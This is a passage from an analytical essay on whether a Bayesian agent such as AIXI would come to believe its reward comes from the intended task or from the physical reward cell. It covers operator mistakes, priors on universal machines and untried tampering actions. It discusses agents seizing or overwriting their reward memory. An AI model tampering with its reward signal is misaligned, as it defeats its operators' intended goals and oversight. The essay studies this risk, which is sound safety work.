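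A separate argument applies to agents that observe more than a chessboard, as most useful agents would. If the world model contains a simulated operator who wants correct answers, the task program may be able to refer to what the operator wants instead of defining correctness.

### How long a small world lasts

Let S be the length of the small-world model, which for chess covers the board, the legal moves and the opponent's habits. The task program takes S + T bits and the mechanism program takes W + L. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S + T is 5,000 and W + L is 1,005,000. The prior odds in favour of the task would then be 2^1,000,000 to 1. An error of a few thousand bits in T or L would make no practical difference.

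The lead lasts only while the chess model predicts about as well as the physical one. A human opponent might blunder more often when the room is hot, and a program that simulates the room could anticipate some of the blunders. Write x_t for the observation and reward in step t, and define the physical program's saving in that step as

$$s_t=\log_2\frac{P_{\text{physical}}(x_t\mid\text{history so far})}{P_{\text{small}}(x_t\mid\text{history so far})}$$

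If the physical program gave a probability of 1/2 to the move that the opponent made, and the chess program gave it 1/8, the saving is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. By Bayes' rule, each step multiplies the odds by 2 to the power of the saving. After n steps,

$$\log_2(\text{odds for the physical program})=\sum_{t=1}^{n}s_t-\big[(W+L)-(S+T)\big]$$

The physical program overtakes when its total saving exceeds its extra length. If it is 1,000,000 bits longer and saves 2 bits per step, that happens after 500,000 steps.

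The odds shift from about a million to one in favour of the chess program at step 499,990 to about a million to one against it at step 500,010. An observer who looked at the agent's beliefs at step 400,000 would have no reason to expect this reversal.

But the crossover can also come much later, because the physical program has to beat the best small-world program, not just the simplest one. Suppose adding 5,000 bits about the opponent's favourite openings to the chess program would save it 1.5 of the 2 bits per step. The physical program is then only 995,000 bits longer, but it saves only half a bit per step, so it needs 1,990,000 steps to catch up. If the opponent is a deterministic chess engine that the small-world model reproduces exactly, the physical program saves nothing per step and never catches up.

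Rare faults don't help the physical program much. Suppose a crash interrupts one game in a million. The chess program can include a one-in-a-million chance of interruption with few extra bits, and then loses about 20 bits each time a crash happens. Even a physical program that predicted every crash would need about 50,000 of them, or 50 billion games, to make up for being a million bits longer.

### Mixed programs

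A program can use the physical world model to predict observations and still compute reward from the task. This mixed program competes with the other two, so the mechanism hypothesis doesn't automatically dominate once the model's better predictions of the observations make up for its added length.

| Program | Computes observations from | Computes reward from | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | Chess model | Winning | S + T |
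| Mixed | Physical world model | Winning | W + T |
| Mechanism | Physical world model | Reward cell | W + L |

The mixed program and the mechanism program make the same savings on observations, so both overtake the small-world program, at nearly the same time if T and L are much smaller than W. When these two programs are compared with each other, W cancels and the odds are again 2^(T−L) in favour of the mechanism.

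But T may have grown in the meantime. In the small world, a rule for winning might take only 20 bits, because the chess model already supplies the board and the legal moves. A physical model made of atoms has no board. The mixed program could carry the whole chess model along just to compute the reward, which would make its reward rule 5,000 bits long. If L is 50, the odds are then 2^4,950 to 1 in favour of the mechanism. With these numbers, the agent goes within a few dozen steps from near-certainty that reward comes from winning to near-certainty that it comes from the cell, although nothing unusual has happened to its rewards.

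The mixed program might save some of those bits by using the chess software on the simulated computer. The easiest thing to copy is the variable in which the software records a win, but an agent might overwrite that variable in memory, so a program that copied it would be another version of the mechanism hypothesis. A task program has to compute the win from the position.

### Will advanced agents have small worlds?

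Cohen doesn't expect the chess case to be typical of the agents that matter, because contributing to the economy usually means interacting with the real world. He acknowledges exceptions such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices. Each works on a small, well-defined problem whose solutions are valuable outside it. But a person had to notice that those problems were worth solving. Cohen thinks a very advanced agent would be better at this than people are, so its operators would have little reason to confine it to one such problem. He also expects developers to build many agents on top of pre-trained world models, in which case representing computers and memory cells would add much less to the length of a hypothesis.

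The claim about operators is a forecast about their incentives, and it seems plausible but not certain. Operators who accepted the argument about small worlds would have a reason to use such worlds, because the mechanism hypothesis starts with a much lower prior there.

The claim about pre-trained models seems right. AIXI has no separate training phase, but one could give it the same data as a long stretch of history before the first reward. The physical model could then save its million bits before the agent had any reward to explain, so the small-world program would never have a significant lead. But this helps the mixed program exactly as much as it helps the mechanism program. Pre-training on human writing might also shorten T, since people write a great deal about what they want, and it might shorten L, since they also write about computers. The reply therefore defeats the argument from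 small worlds but doesn't show whether T or L is shorter, and Cohen doesn't claim that it does.

He has another reason to doubt that a large bias against the mechanism would survive in a capable agent. Ruling out, without evidence, a hypothesis that people would find reasonable looks dogmatic, and dogmatic agents tend to do badly. This argument doesn't easily apply to the Solomonoff prior. The chess agent gives the physical program a weight so low that it looks dogmatic, but the weight recovers as soon as the physical program predicts better. A bias between the mixed program and the mechanism program doesn't hurt the agent's performance as long as both predict the same rewards, so a competent agent could keep that bias.

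### Referring to the operator's wishes

If the task program can refer to the simulated operator's wishes, T is only the length of the reference. That might be 400 bits (an invented figure), where a full specification of good advice took 8,000. With L at 50, the odds in favour of the mechanism drop from 2^7,950 to 2^350, but the prior favours the task program only if the reference takes fewer than 50 bits.

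In *Kolmogorov Complexity, Solomonoff Induction, and the Philosophical Limits of Aligned AGI*, Kannappan states the optimistic view and gives "what a fully informed, reflectively coherent human would prefer" as an example of a short specification of human values. Working out what the phrase implies for a particular action would take an enormous amount of computation, but the Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise computation, and he concludes that a learner of this kind would end up close to the correct specification. However, he doesn't derive the specification's length. The phrase is short for a reader who already knows what it means to prefer something, but a program would need code for that knowledge.

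*Can few shot learning teach AI right from wrong* describes the underlying problem as one of reference. Giving an AI examples is an attempt to point at something, in the hope that the AI will find that thing and not just look at the finger. Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* traces the steps between the two in an example where people teach an AI to recognise strawberries. A farm grows a strawberry, one user puts it on a pedestal, and a second user sees it, classifies it and presses a button for "positive instance". The AI gets its label from the button, although the users mean the strawberry.

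The chain from answer to reward cell has the same structure. The operator's wishes explain why one link, the belief that an answer is correct, leads to the next, pressing 1, but they aren't a link themselves. To refer to a key or a cell, a program only has to pick out an object at a place, but to refer to a wish, it has to identify the wish from the operator's behaviour or brain activity.

### What behaviour leaves open

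*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) asks whether a preference for simplicity is enough to identify a person's wishes from their behaviour. It assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's policy, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person would add no information. The observer must split the policy into a reward function R, which gives a number for how much the person wants each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's competence and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the policy π if p(R) = π.

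Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner makes the two compatible. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the given policy. So even complete knowledge of what people do can't, on its own, rule out any hypothesis about what they want.

One would hope that simplicity excludes such planners, and the main result is that it doesn't exclude them by much. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs that fit any policy but would be absurd as accounts of a person. Applied to the operator, they are:

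- The operator wants nothing and presses keys by rote.
- The operator wants to do exactly what the operator does, and always picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The operator wants to avoid doing exactly that, and always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Take the shortest compatible pair, whatever it is. Applying its planner to its reward function produces π, and a few further instructions turn π into any of the three absurd pairs. If those instructions never add more than c bits, then

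$$K(\text{absurd pair})\le K(\text{shortest compatible pair})+c$$

A similar construction works on the sensible account of the operator. Let −p be the planner that responds to any reward function as p would respond to its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R), so an operator who wants correct answers and is fairly good at rewarding them behaves exactly like one who wants wrong answers but rewards correct ones just as reliably. The two descriptions differ in length by at most c.

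These proofs assume a programming language in which c is small. But even a small c matters under the Solomonoff prior. If the shortest program for the negated pair is the program for the sensible pair plus 10 bits of instructions to flip both signs, the sensible pair gets 1,024 times the weight of the negated pair. So the theorem doesn't show that the prior prefers an absurd account. That would require the sensible pair to be much longer than the shortest pair, which Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture but don't prove.

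They support it by pointing out how much a sensible pair has to contain. In one experiment, people changed what they were willing to pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A sensible pair has to treat this as a bias, give its exact size, and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which behaviour is rational, across cultures and sometimes with their own earlier judgements, and the pair has to settle each case. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer people's wishes from their behaviour and haven't found one.

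I don't think these considerations settle the matter. They mostly show that the sensible pair is long, but the conjecture is that it is longer than necessary to produce the policy. If people really do act by planning for what they want, with biases, then the shortest program for their behaviour might already contain the sensible pair, and every absurd pair would be that program plus a little extra. One reviewer of an earlier draft objected that the key assumption was strong and unjustified and that the constant might be large, but found the explanation in the authors' response convincing and raised the score (NeurIPS, 2018).

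### From behaviour to rewards

The result doesn't apply directly to AIXI, which receives rewards as well as observing the operator. Suppose the task program outputs a 1 whenever the operator wants the answer given. A program that treated the operator as wanting wrong answers would have output 0 for every correct answer so far, and the first few rewards would have refuted it. A program that treated the operator as wanting nothing would have no basis for computing a reward. So the reward history excludes the crudest misreadings of what the operator wants, which behaviour alone could not do.

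It doesn't exclude the subtler ones. A program could treat the operator as wanting whatever answers lead to pressing 1, like the pair in which people want to do exactly what they do. This program fits every reward in the history, but it also gives full reward to a wrong answer that convinces the operator, so it is again a hypothesis about the key. To avoid this, the program needs some basis for classifying that press as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann say observation can't supply this sort of judgement, which requires what they call normative assumptions. For AIXI, the bits that encode these assumptions count towards T.

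More data about the operator wouldn't necessarily help, either. Data never changes the relative odds of theories that make identical predictions, and *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* applies this to sets of preferences. This is harmless in physics, where either theory can be used for prediction. But two accounts of the operator's wishes can make the same predictions about everything the operator will ever do and still differ on whether a particular answer was good. Task programs that use these accounts would then assign that answer different rewards.

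A simulated operator does have internal workings, which a policy lacks. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. The two motives are exact opposites in this hand, but either could lead her to call. Her algorithm could reveal which one she has. If she wants the money, it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above a half. If she wants Bob to win, it estimates her chance from his manner and calls if the chance is below a half.

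Reading the algorithm this way relies on variables with helpful names, such as one for the probability of winning. The parts of a brain aren't labelled, and Armstrong and Mindermann note that somebody would have to establish what each one stands for. In an online discussion with Armstrong, Steven Byrnes guessed that even a perfect model of the human brain wouldn't help without a function that takes a snapshot of the brain and returns the person's beliefs, preferences and biases. (Armstrong replied only that a post on this was about to appear.) When a task program refers to the operator's wishes, T is roughly the length of that function, or of as much of it as the task needs.

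### Can the reference be as short as an address?

The program could avoid the function by copying the simulated operator, showing the copy the question and the answer, giving it a library and a year to check, and using its verdict as the reward. The program would then not need to define a wish or specify where in the brain to find one. The copy would probably reject a wrong answer that convinces the real operator.

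The task program still has to extract the verdict from the simulation, and the shortest way may be to have the copy press a simulated key and then read the cell. A program that does this needs the same L bits that the mechanism program uses, plus the bits that set up the copy, the library and the year, so it is always longer than the mechanism program. If the set-up takes 100 bits, the prior favours the mechanism by 2^100 to 1, or about 10^30 to 1.

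The program would do better only if it had a more direct route to the operator's wishes than to the cell, and that depends on how the world model represents things. If the model simulates atoms, the cell is a small patch of silicon that stays in place, while a wish is a pattern spread across many neurons, and it is hard to see how a few dozen bits could locate it. If the model works at the level of people and furniture, the wish may be easier to locate than the cell. Such a model might well have a variable for what the operator wants, because it helps to predict what the operator types, and selecting that variable could take 10 bits. The model might represent the computer only as a box under the desk, in which case the mechanism program would first have to describe what is inside it.

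The Solomonoff prior doesn't penalise simulating atoms, which is some reason to expect the first kind of model and hence a shorter reference to the cell. But this is a guess about programs that nobody has written. The second kind of model doesn't clearly favour the intended task either. A variable that helps predict the operator's behaviour can represent a wish only if it is kept separate from the variables for the operator's errors. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the shortest description of the behaviour won't separate them the way we would.

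## How the choice of universal machine changes the odds

All the bit counts so far depend on an unspecified universal machine. An instruction to read a memory cell might take 50 bits on one machine and 5,000 on another, while a rule for good advice might take 500 bits on the first and 20 on the second. The choice of machine can therefore determine whether the task program or the mechanism program is shorter.

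### The invariance theorem

The string of bits that makes one universal machine, U, imitate another, V, is an interpreter, much like the software that lets a computer run programs written in another language. Write K_U(V) for the length of the shortest such string, and K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of x on U. The invariance theorem, as stated by Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), is

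$$K_U(x)\le K_U(V)+K_V(x)$$

When U is given an interpreter for V followed by V's shortest program for x, it simulates V and outputs x. U's shortest program for x is therefore longer than V's by at most the length of the interpreter. Swapping U and V gives the corresponding limit in the other direction. So if neither interpreter is longer than c bits, the complexity of any object differs by at most c bits between the two machines. The same argument works for environment programs.

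If switching from U to V makes the task program c bits longer and the mechanism program c bits shorter, the difference between their lengths shifts by 2c bits and the odds change by a factor of 2^(2c). In the example about good advice, the mechanism program was 450 bits shorter. The theorem allows a switch of machines to cancel that lead if each interpreter is at least 225 bits long, which is only about 28 characters of plain text.

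The odds may well shift by less than the limit. If V has no instruction for multiplication, both programs need extra bits to define it, and those bits cancel in the ratio. The odds change only if switching to V changes the difference in length between the two programs.

The theorem is most reassuring when two machines are fixed and the strings get longer and longer, because the complexity per symbol then converges to the same value on both. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that the theorem gives no such assurance for a single given string. Two machines chosen after the string can give it complexities that differ by any amount. The task program and the mechanism program are likewise fixed before the machine is chosen, so a suitable choice of machine can put either of them ahead.

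### A machine for either answer

Müller gives an example of how large the disagreement can be. On an ordinary machine U, a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no short program, so its probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). A second machine, V, checks the first bit of its input. If the bit is 0, V prints those million tosses. If the bit is 1, V runs the rest of the input as a program for U. V is universal, because any program for U runs on V with a 1 in front. But the string has a one-bit program on V, so its probability there is more than 1/2.

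The same construction works for an environment program. A task-first machine runs the task program if the first input bit is 0, and passes the rest of the input to U if it is 1. The task program is then one bit long and has half the prior weight. All the programs for U, including the mechanism program, become one bit longer and share the remaining weight. A mechanism-first machine uses the 0 for the mechanism program instead. The table shows the results for an invented world model of a million bits, with T = 500 and L = 50.

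| Machine | Task program | Mechanism program | Prior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary machine U | 1,000,500 bits | 1,000,050 bits | 2^450 to 1 for the mechanism |
| Task-first | 1 bit | 1,000,051 bits | 2^1,000,050 to 1 for the task |
| Mechanism-first | 1,000,501 bits | 1 bit | 2^1,000,500 to 1 for the mechanism |

A much smaller change can reverse the order too. Suppose someone adds a 10-bit instruction that replaces the 500-bit rule for good advice and leaves the rest of the machine roughly as it was. T falls to 10 and L is still about 50, so the odds are now 2^40 to 1, or about a trillion to one, in favour of the task. U can imitate the new machine with a program only a little more than 500 bits long, which is far shorter than the world model.

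The priors of these machines are Solomonoff priors like any other, even though the machines look rigged. Sterkenburg presents a theorem that universal machines give the same set of priors as mixing all the hypotheses in Solomonoff's class with computable weights, so choosing a machine amounts to choosing weights. He reports that many people regard this subjectivity as a main challenge for Solomonoff's theory.

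Genewein and colleagues call the universal prior "not an arbitrary choice" and say that algorithmic information theory motivates it from first principles. That is a reasonable defence of giving simple programs more weight, but it gives no reason to measure simplicity on one machine rather than another.

### More data doesn't remove the constant

People who use the Solomonoff prior for prediction can usually ignore the choice of universal machine. Each bit that a machine adds to the length of the true program raises the limit on their total error by only about 0.7, which is negligible over a long enough history.

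The same is true of hypotheses that make different predictions. In the chess example, the physical program saved 2 bits per step, so on a universal machine that made it 1,000 bits longer, it would need 500 more steps to become the more probable hypothesis.

But as long as the task program and the mechanism program predict the history equally well, the history doesn't change their relative odds, so a handicap of 1,000 bits does not shrink.

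### Priors that decide what AIXI does

The choice of universal machine can also determine which actions an agent ever tries. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that the invariance theorem has no counterpart for AIXI. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but not necessarily the results of those it never takes. Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors under which AIXI behaves badly.

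The indifference prior applies to an agent with a finite lifetime of m cycles. In the version with two possible actions, 0 and 1, the new machine reads the first m bits of each program as a list of switches. If the switch for a cycle is 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program. Every list of switches has the same weight, so whatever the agent does, the rest of the program is equally likely to receive any sequence of actions.

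Suppose an agent lives for a single cycle, and on the ordinary machine its left button is worth 0.16 and its right button 0.20. On the new machine each button has an even chance of acting as the other, so both are worth 0.18. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is optimal under the new machine's prior, whatever rewards the agent expects. AIXI's choice then depends only on how it breaks ties, and it has no more reason to seize the reward cell than to leave it alone.

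The machine must be built for a particular m and has no programs of m bits or fewer. Leike and Hutter consider this machine unnatural. The theorem also fails if the agent lives longer than the machine was designed for.

The dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow a policy chosen in advance. Let π be any computable policy, ξ an ordinary universal mixture of environments, and ε a small positive number. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν gives it a reward of 0, and it goes on giving 0 forever. They call this hell. The new mixture is

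$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

ν and ξ make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so their relative weights don't change. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1+ε) for ν and ε/(1+ε) for ξ. With ε = 0.01, that is about 99 per cent for ν and 1 per cent for ξ.

Values are scaled so that the most the agent could get is 1. Obeying π is worth the same under ν as under ξ, say 0.3. Disobeying is worth nothing under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so it is worth at most about 0.0099 overall, and AIXI obeys. The theorem is that π's action is the only optimal one after any history in which the agent has followed π so far and expects more than ε, according to ξ, from continuing to follow it. If that expected value falls to ε or below, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may lose little by disobeying.

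Let π be a policy of answering questions and never touching the reward device. Inside ξ, the mechanism program may outweigh the task program by 2^450 to 1, but an AIXI with this dogmatic prior still answers questions as long as the policy's expected reward under ξ is more than ε. If π is instead a policy of answering a thousand questions and then trying to seize the cell, AIXI with the corresponding dogmatic prior makes the attempt. It does so even if ξ strongly favours the task program and the attempt's expected reward under ξ is very small, provided that ε is smaller still. Leike and Hutter prove that for a finite lifetime a small enough ε always exists, so any computable policy is AIXI's only optimal policy under some universal prior. Therefore, neither "AIXI seizes its reward" nor "AIXI leaves it alone" is true for all universal machines.

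Later work on AIXI accepts the result. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions a conjecture that AIXI would almost surely come to act optimally in any computable environment, and explains that a bad universal prior can prevent this. Leike and Hutter attribute this failure to too little exploration. They describe an agent, BayesExp, whose average performance approaches the best possible whichever universal machine is used, but it does so by taking exploratory actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

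### What a written program can prove

Even if everyone agreed on a machine, writing a program for each hypothesis and counting the bits would give only an upper bound on the length of the hypothesis's shortest program. A shorter one might exist, and no general procedure can rule that out.

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) notes that the Solomonoff prior is semi-computable but not computable. A computer can run more and more programs and add up the weights of those that produce a given string, and the total never goes down. The odds between two hypotheses are a ratio of two such totals, so the estimated odds can move in either direction as the search continues. If the shortest programs found so far are 1,000,500 bits for the task and 1,000,050 bits for the mechanism, the estimate is 2^450 to 1 in favour of the mechanism. If the search later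 finds a task program of 1,000,000 bits, the estimate becomes 2^50 to 1 in favour of the task.

The direct way to prove that the mechanism program is shorter would be to exhibit one and show that no task program is as short. Gregory Chaitin's incompleteness theorem limits proofs that no short program exists. Any consistent set of axioms can prove that a string's complexity exceeds n bits only for n up to a fixed limit, which is not much more than the length of a program that lists everything the axioms imply. For example, axioms that fit on a few pages can't prove that any string needs a program of at least a million bits.

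The order of the two hypotheses is easy to prove on the task-first machine, where only one program is as short as one bit. Nobody has proved either order for a machine that wasn't designed to produce it.

### Do natural machines agree?

The claim that all natural universal machines would put the same reward program first needs a definition of "natural" that doesn't already assume the answer. The claim may be true. Ordinary programming languages resemble one another, and few people would choose a rigged machine, such as one with a one-bit instruction for giving good advice.

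Leike and Hutter consider requiring a short interpreter in each direction, so that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with few extra bits. This would exclude the task-first machine, which U can imitate only by storing a million-bit program, but it wouldn't exclude every dogmatic prior. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can imitate U with at most 7 extra bits, and U can imitate the dogmatic machine with little more than descriptions of U, π and ε. If π is a simple policy, such as always pressing the left button, both interpreters could be short. Leike and Hutter also point out that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

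The test is still useful for judging a lead of a particular size. Suppose people agree to call two machines similar if each can imitate the other in 1,000 bits or fewer. A lead of more than 2,000 bits on one machine then holds on every machine similar to it. The lead of 7,950 bits over a full specification of good advice would therefore hold, but the lead of 350 bits over a reference to the operator's wishes could disappear or reverse.

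*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) proposes settling on a "Schelling point" machine, meaning one that people can all be expected to pick. They could still program in whatever languages they liked by supplying interpreters. The aim is to keep the hidden constants in the paper's theorems small, and agreement seems enough for that. Agreement would also fix the prior odds between the task and mechanism hypotheses, but a different choice of machine might have favoured the other hypothesis.

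*Realism about the external world* (2026) builds a theory on priors of this kind and treats a claim as a prediction of the theory only if it holds on every universal machine. By that standard, the Solomonoff prior favours neither hypothesis about reward, because the task-first machine favours one and the mechanism-first machine favours the other.

Müller tried to derive a natural weighting of machines from mathematics alone. He noticed that his rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. So he imagined a random walk among universal machines. At each step, the current machine reads a random bit and from then on behaves like some other machine. If that other machine is universal, the walk moves to it. At least one of the two possible bits always leads to a universal machine. If the walk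 spent a stable share of its time at each machine, these shares could serve as weights, and rigged machines should get very little weight.

Müller proved that no such stable distribution exists over all universal machines. He constructed an endless chain in which the i-th machine leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). A walk that enters at the first machine has about a 29 per cent chance of following the chain forever. Some restricted sets of machines do have a stable distribution, but relabelling all their outputs gives another set that works equally well.

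Relabelling matters because there are many ways to encode the world in bits. One designer might put the reward before the camera image and another after it, and neither order is more natural. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail for this reason. He proves this only for his own approach and argues informally that it extends to others, but nobody seems to have found a way to remove the dependence.

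Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the choice either. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives every universal machine some weight and mixes their priors. He proves that the result is always the Solomonoff prior of some single machine, so choosing the weights is another way of choosing a machine. Data can shift weight towards machines that predict well, but it can't favour the task-first machine over the mechanism-first machine, or the reverse, if both reward programs are deterministic and reproduce the history. Each machine then gives that history a probability of one half from its one-bit program, plus the same small amount from U, so the odds between the two machines don't change.

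## What observation can and cannot settle

If both reward programs reproduce a history exactly, that history doesn't change the odds the prior gave them. But operators make mistakes and hardware fails, and the two programs may then predict different rewards. The agent may also do something that makes their predictions differ. Cohen and colleagues claim that the hypothesis about the key will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs because it is true. Their claim depends on events like these, unless the prior already favours that hypothesis.

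A true hypothesis has an advantage. If everything is deterministic, false programs drop out when they make a wrong prediction, so the true program's share of the weight can only grow. If chance is involved, the share can fall for a while, but Cohen and colleagues prove for their own agent that, with probability 1, it stays above some positive number forever. Their proof shows that the expected value of 1 divided by the share never rises. If the true hypothesis starts with a thousandth of the weight, the probability that it has less than a hundred-thousandth at any given later time is therefore at most 1 per cent.

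But this only guarantees that the true hypothesis keeps some weight, not that it gains any on rivals that predict equally well.

### What the convergence theorem covers

The best-known guarantee for Bayesian agents is about predictions. Let V_μ^π be the reward that a policy π can actually expect in the true environment μ, and let V_ξ^π be the agent's own estimate, averaged over its mixture of environment programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that if μ is in the mixture, then for any policy π

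$$V_\xi^\pi(h_{<t})-V_\mu^\pi(h_{<t})\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty$$

with probability 1, where h_{<t} is the history that π has produced in μ before step t.

The proof uses the weight w that the mixture gives μ. The mixture assigns any event at least w times its true probability, so nothing that can really happen has probability zero. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins implies that the mixture's predictions about the whole future then approach the true ones. Expected reward depends only on those predictions, so it converges too.

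For the deterministic case, *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) explains the limit on prediction errors with a weighted majority vote among the programs that still fit the observations. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, but the true program is never eliminated.

To apply such results to an agent, Cohen and colleagues imagine an outside observer who knows the agent's policy and watches the whole exchange. For the observer, the actions, observations and rewards form one sequence, so theorems about predicting sequences apply. But the sequence contains only the results of actions that the agent took. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* notes that the agent therefore learns only the value of actions it takes. *Exploration Potential* (2016) adds that the agent's model of the environment need not converge to the truth.

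In the question-answering example, the untried action might be to print the string that sets the reward cell to 1.

| Action | Task program predicts | Mechanism program predicts | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer with the string | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the agent gives the task program 99 per cent of the weight and the mechanism program 1 per cent. It expects a reward of 0.01 from the third action but would get 1. If it never takes that action, its prediction can stay wrong by 0.99 forever without contradicting the theorem.

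The theorem gives no deadline either. Hutter compares a hypothesis that predicts an endless run of ones with another that predicts n ones followed by zeros. No observation before step n + 1 can distinguish them, however large n is. Similarly, an agent whose policy is to print the string on question one million will have learned nothing about the string by question 999,999.

Even the guarantee about actions the agent does take depends on how the agent models them. AIXI's environment programs receive actions as inputs. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study a variant, joint AIXI, that uses one universal prior to predict its actions and their results together. They prove that when the reward copies the latest action, joint AIXI never converges to the correct prediction for some sequences of actions. Rescaling the prior so that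 its probabilities add up to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself.

Someone else can try actions on the agent's behalf. Cohen and colleagues let a human mentor take over for some episodes and prove that their agent's predictions become accurate for the mentor's policy as well as its own. However, a mentor who never tampers with the memory provides no evidence about tampering. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, agents that maximise information instead of reward learn the value of actions outside their own policy. So the limit comes from the actions a reward-maximising agent chooses, not from Bayes' rule.

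### When the operator makes mistakes

Suppose the operator misjudges 5 of the first 1,000 answers and presses the wrong key each time. The first mistake rules out the simplest task program, which always outputs 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Only versions of the task hypothesis that allow for mistakes remain.

One version lists the exceptions. There are about 8.25 trillion ways to choose 5 trials out of 1,000, so the list takes

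$$\log_2\binom{1000}{5}\approx 43\text{ bits}$$

plus a few bits to state how many exceptions there are. Another version gives every reward a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrong. The program is hardly any longer, but it assigns the history a probability of only 0.005⁵ × 0.995⁹⁹⁵, or about 2^(−45). Hutter's formula for description length treats the two kinds of cost alike: a hypothesis Q with a description of K(Q) bits can encode data x in K(Q) − log₂ Q(x) bits.

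Whether the 43 bits help the mechanism hypothesis depends on what the agent observes. If it sees only the next question on a prewritten list, a program that reads the key has to make its simulated operator press the wrong key on exactly those five trials. The agent's observations don't show which trials those were, so the program needs the same 43 bits to specify them, and the odds don't change.

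If a camera also shows the operator's hand, every program has to reproduce pictures in which the hand goes to the wrong key five times. This takes 43 bits however the program computes reward. A program that reads the key then needs no more bits to reproduce the five unexpected rewards, but a task program needs another 43.

| What the agent observes | Task program | Program that reads the key | Shift in the odds |
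|---|---|---|---|
| Next question only | 43 bits | 43 bits | None |
| Next question and the operator's hand | 86 bits | 43 bits | About 8 trillion to 1 for the key |

The task program could avoid the second 43 bits by reversing the reward whenever the picture shows the hand on the wrong key. But the reward would then follow the key, because the key and correctness agree in all other cases.

Mistakes that follow a pattern take fewer bits to list. If all five happened in the 100 questions asked after eleven at night, listing them takes only 26 bits. This needn't favour the mechanism, since a task program can also include a higher error rate late at night.

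If the operator keeps making visible mistakes at the same rate, the evidence against the task program grows by about 45 bits per thousand questions. In the even-number example, where T was 10 and L was 50, the prior odds were about a trillion to one in favour of the task. Five visible mistakes would change them to about 7.5 to 1 in favour of the mechanism. A 1,000-bit lead for the task program would last about 22,000 questions. A long enough series of visible mistakes can therefore outweigh any fixed advantage that the choice of universal machine gives the task program.

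But if the operator learns from the five mistakes and never makes another, the evidence stops growing at about 43 bits plus the bits needed to state the number of exceptions. A task program that began 100 bits ahead then stays ahead forever. Even hypotheses that disagree at every step may produce too little evidence to decide between them. Hutter describes a false hypothesis about a coin, with predictions that approach the true ones in a way that lets the lead keep switching between the false hypothesis and the true one.

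### Which link failed

In the five misjudgements, the operator was wrong about whether the answer was correct, but the key and the cell still matched the operator's belief. The mistakes therefore equally support the three hypotheses that reward depends on the belief, on the key, and on the cell. More generally, a fault between two steps can only distinguish hypotheses about earlier steps from hypotheses about later ones.

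| Fault | Counts against | Can favour |
|---|---|---|
| The operator misjudges an answer | Correct answer | Operator's belief, key, cell |
| The operator's finger slips | Correct answer, operator's belief | Key, cell |
| The wire from the key to the cell fails | Correct answer, operator's belief, key | Cell |

The shift of 8 trillion to 1 is therefore not specifically evidence for a physical device. If the hypotheses about the operator's belief and the key had equal weight before the mistakes, they still do afterwards. Human misjudgements are probably much more common than faulty wires, so ordinary operation could provide plenty of evidence that reward doesn't follow correctness, but very little about which later link it follows.

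To learn from faults further down the chain, the agent also needs more detailed observations. Suppose the wire fails once, and the agent receives a 1 although the camera shows the operator pressing 0. A program that reads the key has to encode an exception, and one that reads the cell has to encode how the cell came to hold a 1 that nobody entered. If the failure was unpredictable and the agent has no separate readout of the memory, the two take about the same number of bits. Such a fault favours the later hypotheses only if the agent can observe something other than the reward beyond the faulty link, or if its world model already predicts the fault.

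This is a problem for the claim that the true hypothesis will dominate. In the running example, the hypothesis about the cell is true, but no number of operator mistakes can raise its odds relative to the hypothesis about the key.

### Why a test can refute only one side

An intervention can provide strong evidence without a camera or a memory readout, because every environment program receives the agent's actions as input and so needs no extra bits to encode that the agent printed the string. If the agent prints it with a wrong answer and gets a reward of 1, a mechanism program that correctly models the display software will have predicted that reward without needing extra bits. A deterministic task program will have predicted 0, so its weight falls to zero, and later honest answers cannot restore it.

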